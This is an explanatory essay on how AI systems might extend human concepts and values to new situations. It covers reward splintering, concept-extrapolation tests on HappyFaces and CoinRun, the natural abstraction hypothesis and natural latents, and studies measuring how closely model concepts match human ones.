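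Armstrong accepted that models splinter constantly in this sense. He would reject the reversal because it is more complicated, because other human values do not behave like that, and because people would say they did not want their values to. These reasons are sensible, but they come from knowledge of human values rather than from the formal definition. The machine therefore needs an inductive bias towards human ways of extending a concept, much as Sotala's learner did.

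When several reasonable extensions remain, the machine could ask people which one they meant. *Reward splintering for AI design* proposes using people's preferences about their own preferences, such as a wish for consistency or respect for the individual. If these do not single out one extension, it recommends a conservative mixture of those that remain.

Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of the candidates' scores, though he calls conservative combination a placeholder for a full method. Suppose one plan scores 12 on the first candidate goal and 0.1 on the second, while another scores 5 on both. Adding the scores favours the first plan, by 12.1 to 10. Adding their natural logarithms favours the second, by about 3.2 to 0.2, because a very low score on either goal sharply reduces the total. This doesn't help when the candidates are exact opposites, as in Filan's example.

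### Tests on faces and coins

The practical work starts with ambiguous training data. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman retell an apocryphal story about a vision system trained on photographs of tanks in sunny forests and of empty forests on overcast days. Either "tank" or "sunny" would correctly separate the two sets of photographs. An ordinary classifier would learn one of these concepts, but a system built for concept extrapolation should produce both and find out which one its designers wanted.

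The system can use new, unlabeled data to find candidates worth considering. In an example from the AXRP interview, each training image shows either two handwritten zeros or two handwritten ones, one above the other. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but any single curve of either digit would also be enough to sort the images. If the system later encounters images of a zero above a one, it has evidence that the upper and lower digits can vary separately. If it encounters images in which the left and right halves of a digit have been swapped, it should separate different features.

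Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, released a test of this ability called HappyFaces. In the labelled images, smiling people have the word "HAPPY" written across them and the others have "SAD". The system also receives unlabelled images, and in some of these the word and the expression conflict. It must produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words, without being told which unlabelled images are which.

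Half the images in the final test contain a conflict. A system that sorts the rest correctly and guesses on these will be right 75% of the time, so only scores above 75% are informative. Aligned AI compared its own methods with DivDis, an earlier algorithm that tends to work best when about half the unlabelled images contain a conflict. The best score it reported when 10% of the unlabelled images contained a conflict was 92.5%. The best average score over shares from 0 to 30% was 90.3%.

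One reader thought the task was closer to sorting images into clusters than to extending a concept. The objection has some merit, because the designers had already decided that there were two features to find, each with two values. A machine in an unfamiliar situation could not rely on the number of features and values being fixed in advance.

Aligned AI also tried the approach on CoinRun, where Langosco and colleagues had found that agents learned to go right instead of fetching the coin. As *CoinRun* describes, Armstrong and colleagues first trained an agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. Their system then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, recording images from the first 50 steps of each but receiving no rewards. From these images it generated two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin.

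The researchers then tested two ways of using the candidates. A "prudent" agent maximized their average. For the other, a person looked at one typical high-scoring image for each candidate and chose the image with the coin. That agent then trained for 100,000 steps on its own estimate of the reward. The researchers tested all the agents on 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
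|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Prudent, with no human choice | 65.42% |
| Concept extrapolation with one human choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent did only slightly better than one that always moved right, perhaps because it had learned to avoid obstacles. The agent that used the human choice did considerably better, and in one level it turned back for a coin that the standard agent ignored. This is good evidence that its goal had changed. But it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. Without a comparison with an agent trained on the true reward in such levels, we can't tell how many of these failures came from obstacles and how many from the wrong goal. The algorithm is also proprietary, which makes the result hard for others to check.

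Designers who know what will vary can vary it in training. When Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within just the last 20% of each level, the agent generalised to coins anywhere. Concept extrapolation is meant for cases where designers did not foresee the variation and nobody can supply correct rewards.

Armstrong calls asking a human a "practical stopgap" and thinks it is harder to include the right extension among the candidates. If a machine has narrowed the candidates to making videos of happy people and making people happy, he considers the problem mostly solved. In CoinRun, there were only two candidates, and one was right. If both candidate extensions of "well-being" were bad, a person could not fix the concept by choosing the better one.

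### Extending a value by the reasons for it

Extending a value is harder in one respect than extending a scientific concept. Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, points out that biologists could discard vitalism, the idea of a special life force, when it stopped being useful. A machine that has to prevent human suffering cannot discard the concept of suffering just because its new model works better without it. Observations alone also do not show which extension of a value is right, though they can show that a scientific concept predicts badly.

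Sotala argued in 2016 that a machine told only that people preferred landownership to extend indefinitely upwards could not have worked out the new rule, because it would have lacked the reasons for the preference. An instruction to a boxed machine could therefore include the reasons behind it. One of Sotala's readers imagined telling the machine that people need to know what space it can affect. When its concept of space changed, the machine could then check whether people would still know what space it can affect.

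de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, develops this idea into an answer to what he calls the value generalization problem. People care about far more outcomes than their behaviour can ever reveal. Let V be all of a person's values and S the part that a machine has learned correctly. Its model can match S perfectly and still be wrong about everything else in V. The more outcomes a machine can bring about, the more this matters.

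Data about other people can fill some of the gap, as when Spotify recommends a band that a listener has never heard. It helps less in highly personal situations, and it offers no precedents for events that have never happened. But people can often predict what strangers would want in such cases. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens health, which the cousin presumably values.

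His proposal is to infer values from other values. The value of an outcome o is its intrinsic value r(o) plus its effects on other outcomes x₁ to xₙ that the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ).

In the simple version, his definition of impact can be rearranged as

Impact(o, x) = [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)] × [V(x) − V(not x)].

The first bracket is how much o changes the chance of x, according to the person's beliefs, and the second is how much better the person considers x than its absence. The sum should include only direct effects, because V(x) already accounts for whatever x leads to.

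Suppose Miriam thinks a vaccine would reduce her risk of flu from 10% to 4%, and that having flu would be 100 points worse than not having it. The reduced risk is worth 0.06 × 100, or 6 points. If a sore arm takes away 1 point, being vaccinated is worth 5. If she were already immune, it would be worth −1. A machine that had recorded only that Miriam likes vaccination would have no basis for changing its estimate.

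The same reasoning could limit how far upward landownership extends. A plane far above a farm has almost no impact because it hardly changes the chance that the crops will grow or the family will sleep, but a plane just above the roof has a large one. The machine could derive the boundary from its estimates of these effects, even if nobody had said how high ownership should reach.

De Font-Reaulx supports the account with philosophical argument and neuroscientific evidence that people compute expected value, but he does not test it in a machine. He rejects the claim that human values are irreducibly complex. Some judgments fit his account poorly. For example, most people condemned the brother and sister in Haidt's story even though its details ruled out the reasons they gave.

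The method also relies on people's beliefs, which may be false. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who values smoking only because they think it barely affects their health. He leaves open whether a machine should help this person smoke or act on what they would want if they knew the facts. The choice matters whenever a machine's new concepts come with knowledge the person lacks.

Finally, a chain of reasons has to end somewhere. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume's example of a man who exercises for his health and wants health because sickness is painful, but can give no further reason for hating pain. If a machine came to divide what the man calls "pain" into several states, it would have no deeper value to use in working out which he wanted to avoid.

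## Is there reason to expect people and machines to form the same concepts?

The man who hates pain would be safer if the machine's new model kept a concept of pain much like his own. Jacob Cannell argues that good learners converge, which suggests that the model usually would. The most developed version of this argument is the natural abstraction hypothesis of John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher. A natural abstraction is a summary of part of the world that we would expect many different learners to form.

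### Information that survives at a distance

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) starts from the observation that most facts about an object make no difference to anything far away from it. A gear contains a huge number of jostling atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to how far the gear has turned.

A simple model of a gas, in which tiny balls bounce around a sealed box without losing energy, shows why so much information disappears. Any measurement of the balls will have small errors. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 interview, Wentworth explains that each collision roughly doubles the uncertainty about a ball's direction. At that rate, an error of a billionth of a degree exceeds a full circle after 39 collisions. The measurements soon become useless for predicting where any ball is, but the energy of the gas, the number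 of balls and the volume of the box stay the same. These three numbers are enough to work out the temperature and pressure, and almost nothing else about the original arrangement still helps to predict the gas's later state.

Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar idea at MIRI, points out that a superintelligence would have to make the same prediction as a competent human physicist unless it could measure and simulate the gas almost perfectly.

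Wentworth's "telephone theorem" extends the idea to anything whose influence spreads step by step. Let X₀ be the state of an object, and let X₁, X₂ and so on be layers of the world around it, where the object affects each layer only through the one before. The mutual information I(X₀; Xₜ), which measures how much layer t reveals about the object, can only fall or stay level:

I(X₀; X₁) ≥ I(X₀; X₂) ≥ I(X₀; X₃) ≥ …

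The amount of information cannot fall below zero, so it must eventually level off, and from then on each layer passes on almost everything it receives. Information that lost 1% at every layer would be down to less than 1% of its original amount after 460 layers, so only information that is almost perfectly preserved at each layer can reach distant ones.

### Several claims in one hypothesis

The hypothesis combines claims that could be true or false separately. One is that most physical systems have much smaller summaries that contain everything relevant to distant parts of the world. Science gives this a good deal of support. Billions of things could affect the speed of a sled on a slope, including the phase of the moon, yet controlling about a dozen is enough to get the same speed each time. The telephone theorem doesn't establish the claim, because it implies only that the surviving information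 is well preserved, not that there is little of it. When critics pointed this out, Wentworth conceded that he had been "a bit overexcited".

Many different learners would also have to find these summaries. A mouse fleeing a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each hair lies, because the hairs don't affect the mouse in any way it could predict. The same is true of a dog chasing the cat or a robot trying not to step on it, because they need to predict similar things even though their goals differ.

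The summaries would also have to include human concepts. Wentworth's favourite evidence is that babies learn a word like "apple" from one or two examples. Labels alone cannot single out a concept, so a baby must already favour a few candidates before hearing the word. Natural abstractions would explain which ones. But babies also have the same kind of brain as the people teaching them, so an inherited bias would explain their success equally well, and a machine would not have that bias.

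Finally, the things people value would have to be natural abstractions. Wentworth argues that people care about trees, windows and other people, not quantum fields, so the objects of their values are at least the kind of thing that could be natural abstractions. He later put the probability that the hypothesis is true and covers these objects at 85% or more. He was less sure that human values themselves are natural abstractions, partly because they vary so much between cultures. A machine could therefore share human concepts of a person, a house and a promise, but not of what makes breaking the promise wrong.

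Even where people and machines find the same groupings, they may draw the borders differently. Asked whether a whale is a fish, Wentworth told AXRP that words refer to clusters of similar things, that clusters can overlap, and that a whale lies at least on the edge of both the fish and mammal clusters. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar point from a different theory. Many cultures independently formed a concept of water, but astronomers moved the boundary of "planet" and left Pluto outside. Hu treats a concept as a part of experience that a learner can reconstruct from the rest, and assigns each new case to whichever of the competing concepts gives the shorter description of it. The molecular smiley that Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed about is a border case of this kind.

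### When one model must contain another's concept

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) address de Blanc's problem of translating a concept from one model to another. They ask when a translation is certain to exist, whereas de Blanc searched for the best one available.

Suppose Alice and Bob have different models that make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each model explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable, something the agent infers rather than observes. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions. Under the first, called mediation, the parts are independent once we know Λ:

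P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

Under the other, redundancy, either part alone is enough to work out Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The temperature of a gas nearly meets both conditions. Any sizeable portion of the gas has nearly the same temperature, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about how the molecules in one portion are moving from the motions of those in a distant portion.

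For an exact example, suppose a factory fills each bag with marbles of one colour, red or blue, but makes each marble large or small at random. Alice and Bob look at two marbles from the same bag.

| Possible latent | Makes the marbles independent? | Can we recover it from either marble? |
|---|---|---|
| The colour | Yes | Yes |
| The colour and the size of the first marble | Yes | No |
| Nothing at all | No | Yes |

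Alice uses the colour as her latent, which is natural. Bob uses the colour and the first marble's size, a clumsier choice that makes the same predictions. Alice's latent is still a function of Bob's, since anyone who knows his can work out hers.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, she can always work it out from any latent Bob might use to make the two parts independent. Each part alone reveals Alice's latent, and Bob's latent has to account for everything the parts have in common, so it must contain hers. They also prove that this is guaranteed only for natural latents. Bob could use a complete description of either marble as his latent, so Alice can be sure of recovering hers only if each marble alone reveals it.

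The guarantee is that Alice's concept can be reconstructed from Bob's model, but not the reverse. Alice cannot reconstruct what Bob has in mind because the colour does not reveal the size of the first marble. Likewise, if a human concept is natural, a machine that meets the assumptions must hold enough information to reconstruct it, but the machine may have other concepts that people cannot reconstruct from their own.

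Real cases are rarely exact, so Wentworth and Lorell also show how errors add up. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does it again. The result of the second batch nearly always shows which side won in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The two batches are independent once we know the bias, so the theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winner. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair.

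These results could help an agent avoid some ontological crises. If an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world and a new theory explains everything that connects them, any natural latent of the old theory is a function of the new theory's latents. An agent's goal about the temperature of a room would then still refer to something after the agent adopted quantum mechanics.

The assumptions leave out some of the cases that matter most for values. An exact natural latent exists only if the two parts share something that can be learned with certainty from either one, and have nothing else in common. For well-being, X₁ could be what people say about how they feel and X₂ the condition of their bodies. The user who had taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol wrote a cheerful message while their liver was in danger. The two parts give different answers about the user's well-being, so well-being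 is not a natural latent over them. If such conflicts are rare, it might be approximately a natural latent, but the approximation would fail in the cases where an assistant most needs the concept. Well-being may be natural over some other pair of parts, but somebody would have to find that pair, and Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents have already agreed on one.

### Objections to the theory

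Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's work in 2023. They thought it had made real conceptual progress but objected that its definitions depend on how one divides the world into variables. Suppose two particles are either both near +5 on a line or both near −5. Either particle's position shows which side both are on, so that information is redundant. Physicists can describe the same system equally well by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The distance is close to zero in both cases, so only the centre of mass shows which side the particles are on, and the information is no longer redundant.

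Wentworth replied that physics favours some divisions over others, because things interact with what is near them and no organism's senses combine information from several distant places into a single signal. Jenner was not convinced, because the centre of mass is a reasonable quantity that combines information from many places. The 2025 theorems take the division as given, so they don't settle this dispute.

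Another objection is that the theory considers what information a learner has but ignores how the learner stores it. An encrypted file contains all the information in the original, but it is useless to a reader without the key. A machine's internal state could likewise contain the information about whether a person is suffering, even if neither its developers nor the rest of the machine had a practical way to extract it. Wentworth agreed completely with this criticism and said it had become his main concern. *Natural Latents* still guarantees only that translation is possible in principle, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to what.

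Soares, in a separate review the same year, objected that a central theorem applied only to an infinite number of variables, so it could not be used for windows, which are finite in number. Chan and colleagues had a similar worry about distance. The speed of a gear matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy, so a theory of what survives at unlimited distance would leave out most of the things people talk about. Wentworth accepted the point and later said the finite case had turned out harder than he expected. The 2025 theorems largely resolve the objection, since they need only two variables and allow for errors.

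They do not answer Soares's larger question of why the world so often allows small, simple summaries. Soares also guessed that once the definition is loose enough to include windows, it will include many other things. Which of them a mind pays attention to would then depend on its design, training and goals. If so, the hypothesis could be true and we would still know little about whether a given machine uses our concepts.

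The hypothesis is also hard to falsify. It predicts that a wide variety of learners will converge, so a defender can treat any learner that does not as an exception. Chan and colleagues were worried that there had been no major experiments almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to run them. He had run some simple checks on networks that read handwritten digits, and said he was trying to get the theory right before producing results that would persuade others.

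### Do neural networks converge?

Other researchers have looked for convergence directly. In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that neural networks come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become larger and more capable. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. A photograph of a dog and the sentence "a dog on a beach" would be two shadows of the same scene, and a good enough model of either would have to recover that scene.

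To measure agreement, Huh and colleagues used pictures with captions. A vision model processes the pictures and a language model the captions, and each model's internal states place the items in a space. For every item i, the researchers list its k nearest neighbours in the first space, A(i), and in the second, B(i). The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

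score = (1/N) Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k,

where N is the number of items. Two models that agreed perfectly would score 1. With 1,000 items and ten neighbours each, unrelated models would score about 0.01. Better language models agreed more closely with vision models, but the highest scores were only around 0.16. That is well above chance, and it also means that most of an item's neighbours differed. Huh and colleagues left open whether it should count as strong agreement.

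Later tests support a limited version of the hypothesis. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a program to convert one text model's vectors into another's without showing it any matching pairs. The converted vectors were close to the correct ones, which would be very unlikely unless the two models' vector spaces had much the same shape. In 2026, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić found that several common measures of similarity rise with network size even when the networks are no more alike. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent similarity in overall layout disappeared, but the same items still tended to be close neighbours in different models.

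Studies of smaller networks have also given mixed results. Different image networks often develop similar internal circuits. But when Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained networks on problems from group theory, the networks differed in which representations they learned and in what order, even with the same design and sequence of examples.

Machines can also agree with one another without agreeing with people. The 2019 paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* describes training an image classifier on pictures in which the only useful clues were patterns that people do not notice. The classifier still did well on ordinary pictures, and the same clues worked for networks of other designs. These networks had converged on real, predictive features of the world that human vision does not use. Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh and colleagues as evidence that modern networks largely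 share their representations, but networks could share some of these only with one another.

### Different senses, cultures and goals

A learner's concepts depend on the information it receives. Daniel Filan, the AXRP interviewer, imagined a house with two antennas pointing in different directions, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth agreed that observers in different directions would form different abstractions of the house. Each abstraction would be natural for the information sent in that direction. Similarly, a machine that knows people only through their messages may form different concepts of them than a doctor who examines them.

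Image classifiers, for example, tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape. One explanation is that they learn from still pictures, whereas our ancestors had to react to the shape of an approaching tiger before they had time to study its stripes. If that is right, training on video should bring machines closer to human concepts. The effect of having different bodies may be harder to remove. Video of people eating would show a machine what hungry people do, but it would not make food matter to the machine as it does to them.

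Concepts also differ between human cultures, which a December 2021 review of the evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis treats as a difficulty for the hypothesis. The review links to Sotala's 2015 post on concepts for the example of Polynesian sailors, who navigated with concepts so unlike those of modern sailors that each group would struggle to follow the other. It does not present Sotala as having anticipated Wentworth.

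The reviewer suggested that the world might offer a limited set of good concepts, from which each culture chooses according to its tools and purposes. Wentworth similarly held that people who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but would form one as soon as they visited somewhere snowy. On this view, people and machines can learn each other's concepts even if they start with different ones, which is a weaker and more plausible claim than convergence.

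### Could a machine's concepts be alien?

Cappelen and Dever argue in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that a machine's outputs could mean things that no human language can express. They imagine a community where people have started dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather reports, traffic data and much else, and finds a crucial factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be an unknown disease, which people could name, or it might not fit any category they have.

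In that example, people at least know that the system is sorting things into groups. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a map-making system that keeps redesigning its methods until its maps mix space, time and politics in ways nobody can read. Fluent English would not prove shared meaning either, because a system could use human words with meanings of its own.

Cappelen and Dever, who are philosophers of language, offer this as a possibility rather than a finding about existing systems. Wentworth could reply that the factor behind the early deaths is like snow, unfamiliar but easy to learn once someone points it out. But he allows that a machine with enough computing power might use summaries too large to fit in a human brain.

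If people did encounter such concepts in a machine, Cappelen and Dever think they could still communicate with it to some extent. One method, which they call bridging, is to find a human concept that plays a similar role. The word "ouch" expresses pain without describing it, but a listener who takes it to mean "I am in pain" will usually respond correctly. The other method is to adopt the machine's concept. People could introduce a word, say "gloobish", for whatever makes the system's red light flash. This is easy but gives them little understanding. Someone who knows no Greek could similarly define a word to mean whatever a line of Homer means, without understanding the line. To use the word as the machine does, people would have to know what gives the machine's states their meaning.

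The difference matters for rules such as Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. A machine with no concept of harm cannot follow this law as written. But it may have another concept that it applies in many of the same cases, and Cappelen and Dever suggest examining what determines how the machine applies that concept. If facts about human flourishing determine this, people may be able to restate the law in the machine's terms.

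## How closely do the concepts of current models match human ones?

People could give a machine a rule like Asimov's more confidently if they knew that its concept of harm was close to theirs. Researchers measure how close two systems' concepts are by their representational alignment, the degree to which the systems judge the same things to be similar. This method can compare a person with a model because neither has to define anything.

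### Measuring a match

One method is to ask which of three things is the odd one out. *VICE* (2022) gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. Anyone who picks the flamingo has in effect judged the suit and the car to be the most similar pair. After many such choices, a program can estimate which qualities the chooser was relying on. It gives each object a list of numbers, one for each quality, none of them negative. The similarity of objects i and j is xᵢ·xⱼ, the sum of the products of their numbers for each quality. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) gives the probability that k is the odd one out as

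P(k) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)].

Suppose that the car is red and that only two qualities matter.

| Object | Man-made | Reddish |
|---|---|---|
| Suit | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1.5 |
| Flamingo | 0 | 1.5 |

The similarity is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 for the car and the flamingo, 1 for the suit and the car, and 0 for the suit and the flamingo. The formula gives a 72% chance that the suit is the odd one out and a 21% chance that the flamingo is. In a model with no dimension for colour, only the suit and the car would have anything in common, and the model would pick the flamingo 58% of the time. In practice the program starts from the recorded choices and searches for the numbers that make them most probable.

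Another method, representational similarity analysis, compares whole tables of similarities. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) points out that pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but people consider pasta more like noodles because of how it looks and tastes. Researchers therefore describe each word by its ratings on several scales and calculate the distance between every two words, making one table for people and another for a model. A rank correlation then measures whether the pairs that are far apart in one table are also far apart in the other. Because the method compares only the tables, it can be used even when the two systems store their concepts in completely different forms.

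Researchers can also build a table of similarities from brain activity, treating two pictures as similar when they produce similar patterns in a scanner. Or they can fit a mapping that predicts the activity at each point in the brain from a model's numbers, which is related to the mapping that Sotala proposed in 2015.

### Everyday objects

The largest comparison of this kind is by Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. They asked GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision to pick the odd one out from sets of three objects, drawn from 1,854 common objects. GPT-3.5 received written descriptions, and Gemini Pro Vision received pictures. Each model answered about 4.7 million questions, the same ones that 12,340 people had answered in an earlier study. These questions cover only 0.44% of the possible triplets.

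Du and colleagues described each set of choices with 66 dimensions to match the earlier human study, so the equal number is not evidence of agreement. However, 42 of Gemini's dimensions and 31 of GPT-3.5's had a correlation above 0.4 with a human dimension. People and both models had dimensions for animals, food and technology. Only people had dimensions for "red", "white" and "tubular", while the models made finer distinctions between kinds of things. For example, GPT-3.5 separated livestock from wild animals and frozen treats from hot drinks.

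The researchers also used brain scans of four people looking at photographs of natural scenes. The gap between the models and humans depended a good deal on the measure. When the researchers compared similarity tables, Gemini's dimensions matched the brain data about 85% as well as the human dimensions did, and GPT-3.5's about 60% as well. When they predicted the activity at each point in the brain, GPT-3.5 reached 90% of the human level and Gemini nearly equalled it. Both models are several generations old, but they are not the only evidence for the general result. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) also reports that concepts learned from text predict human judgments and align with brain activity.

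Within a category, the match looks weaker. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, used 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s. They took the numbers that more than 40 open models use to encode each word and had a standard algorithm sort the words into as many groups as there were human categories. On a scale where 0 is the score expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models' groups averaged about 0.55 at best. Model size mattered little, since the small model BERT-large scored 0.60 and equalled or beat models a hundred times larger.

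People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues checked whether language models also encode "robin" closer to "bird". The rank correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings reached 0.38 for BERT but was below 0.15 for most text-generating models. Differences in typicality matter when an agent has to find the best example of something, because it may agree with people about what counts as well-being and still disagree about which outcome has the most of it.

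Shani and colleagues attribute the difference to models compressing information where people preserve nuance. Their evidence is a score that adds the number of bits a grouping preserves about each item to the spread of the items within each group. Lower scores are better, and the models' groups scored lower than human categories. But the comparison favours the models, because it measures spread in a model's own space, and the sorting algorithm is designed to find groups with little spread there.

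The weak match on typicality may also reflect how the researchers measured it. Du and colleagues made two similarity tables for Qwen2-VL, one from its odd-one-out choices and one from the distances between its internal encodings. The first correlated with the human table at 0.70 and the second at 0.42. For Llama 3.1, the two correlations were close to each other, at 0.51 and 0.49. A model whose encoding of "penguin" lies close to "bird" might therefore still answer that a penguin is an unusual bird.

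### Concepts that people did not have

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, so it could not have picked up human concepts from text. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) nevertheless found that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its network. This is some of the better evidence for Wentworth's view that different learners converge on similar concepts.

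AlphaZero also had concepts that seem to be absent from human play, as Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) found in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. To find a concept, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in some position with a worse line it had considered. Let z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ be its internal states t moves into each. They searched for a direction v, with as few non-zero numbers as possible, such that

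v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ

at every step. Whatever v represents is then more present in the better plan.

The researchers kept a direction only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from positions that illustrated it, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then discarded 27.1% of the remainder because they could reconstruct those directions just as well from the games of human grandmasters.

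In one position, a grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, drew a pawn forward to attack it, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had wanted. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's position, which later made a queen sacrifice worthwhile for White.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

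| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since the group was tiny and the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. The grandmasters may also have simply learned to look for counterintuitive moves. The study can't rule this out because all four studied the solutions, so there was no comparison group.

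In Cappelen and Dever's "gloobish" example, people gain a word for a machine's concept but little understanding of it, whereas the grandmasters seem to have gained some understanding without a word. Chess made this easier because it has a clear test of an unfamiliar idea, which is whether it wins games. People would have no such test for deciding whether to learn or correct a machine's unfamiliar concept of fairness.

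### Concepts without a body

Sotala's first worry in 2015 was that human concepts depend on having a body. Xu and colleagues tested something close to this by having four models from OpenAI and Google rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales, then comparing the ratings with those of thousands of people. Some scales were not directly about the body, such as how exciting a word is. Others measured how strongly people experience what the word refers to through a sense such as smell, or through movements of a body part such as the torso.

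The researchers then tested whether a model agreed with individual people as well as those people agreed with one another. In 16 of 28 comparisons on scales that did not ask about the body, they found no sign that the model agreed less well. The same was true in 4 of 24 comparisons on scales about the senses and 2 of 20 on scales about movement. Models also trained on images did better on scales related to vision. So a lack of bodily experience leaves gaps in a model's concepts, and another source of experience can partly fill them.

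Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, studied one kind of value judgment, the judgment of beauty. In an earlier study, 511 people had rated the beauty of photographs, chosen the emotions they felt and marked where in the body they felt something. Abe and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash similar questions about the same 347 photographs.

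The models' beauty ratings were close to the human average. If people gave a photograph an average of r on a nine-point scale, the models' average was about 0.97r + 1.36, a little over one point higher. For both people and models, higher beauty ratings went with more joy and satisfaction and less disgust. Their reports of bodily sensations were very different. People who found a picture beautiful tended to report a sensation in the upper abdomen. The models' reports mostly showed no such link, and they reported less sensation in the hands and feet for beautiful pictures.

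Abe and colleagues think people may put too little of their inner bodily feeling into words for a model to learn it from text. They also offer a rival explanation, that developers train models not to claim to have a body. One of Anthropic's published principles for training Claude was to prefer responses that do not imply having a body. The methods also differed, with people clicking on a picture of a body and the models giving a number for each of seven body parts.

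The study only partly supports the worry about embodiment, because the models could predict how beautiful people would find an ordinary photograph. But Sotala was mainly concerned with values that change with the state of the body, as when a rat deprived of salt begins to like it. Abe and colleagues did not vary their participants' bodily states, so a model could do well by learning what people usually like.

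### Harm, fairness and other moral concepts

There is less evidence about the concepts that matter most for specifying values. Moral Foundations Theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists, divides moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a simple classifier to detect each of these in the internal states of open models, which gave six concept directions. Their average cosine similarity was 0.26, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The directions would have been nearly identical if the models represented only whether something was morally charged. The models therefore distinguish concerns such as harm and unfairness but represent them as related.

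The theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, will form one group, and that loyalty, authority and sanctity, which hold communities together, will form another. Reblitz-Richardson found no evidence of this grouping, but the test could not have provided much. There are only ten ways to divide six things into two groups of three, so the predicted division had a one-in-ten chance of fitting best by luck, which is above the usual one-in-twenty threshold for statistical significance.

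Other researchers compare models' moral verdicts and reasons with people's. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports that models agreed with human votes on moral dilemmas between 62% and 88% of the time. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared the considerations that people and 11 models identified as relevant to moral cases, and found that the models captured most of what people mentioned. The researchers then examined the 100 cases where people seemed to have raised the most points that models missed. For each model and case, an average of about 2.3 considerations came only from people and 5.2 only from the model.

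The considerations that models missed were often about consequences, harm or benefit. These made up 36% of the considerations that only humans raised, but 15% of those that only models raised. The exact proportions are uncertain because a language model did the final sorting and the cases were not typical. The counts also weight every consideration equally, although a single missed point about harm may decide a case.

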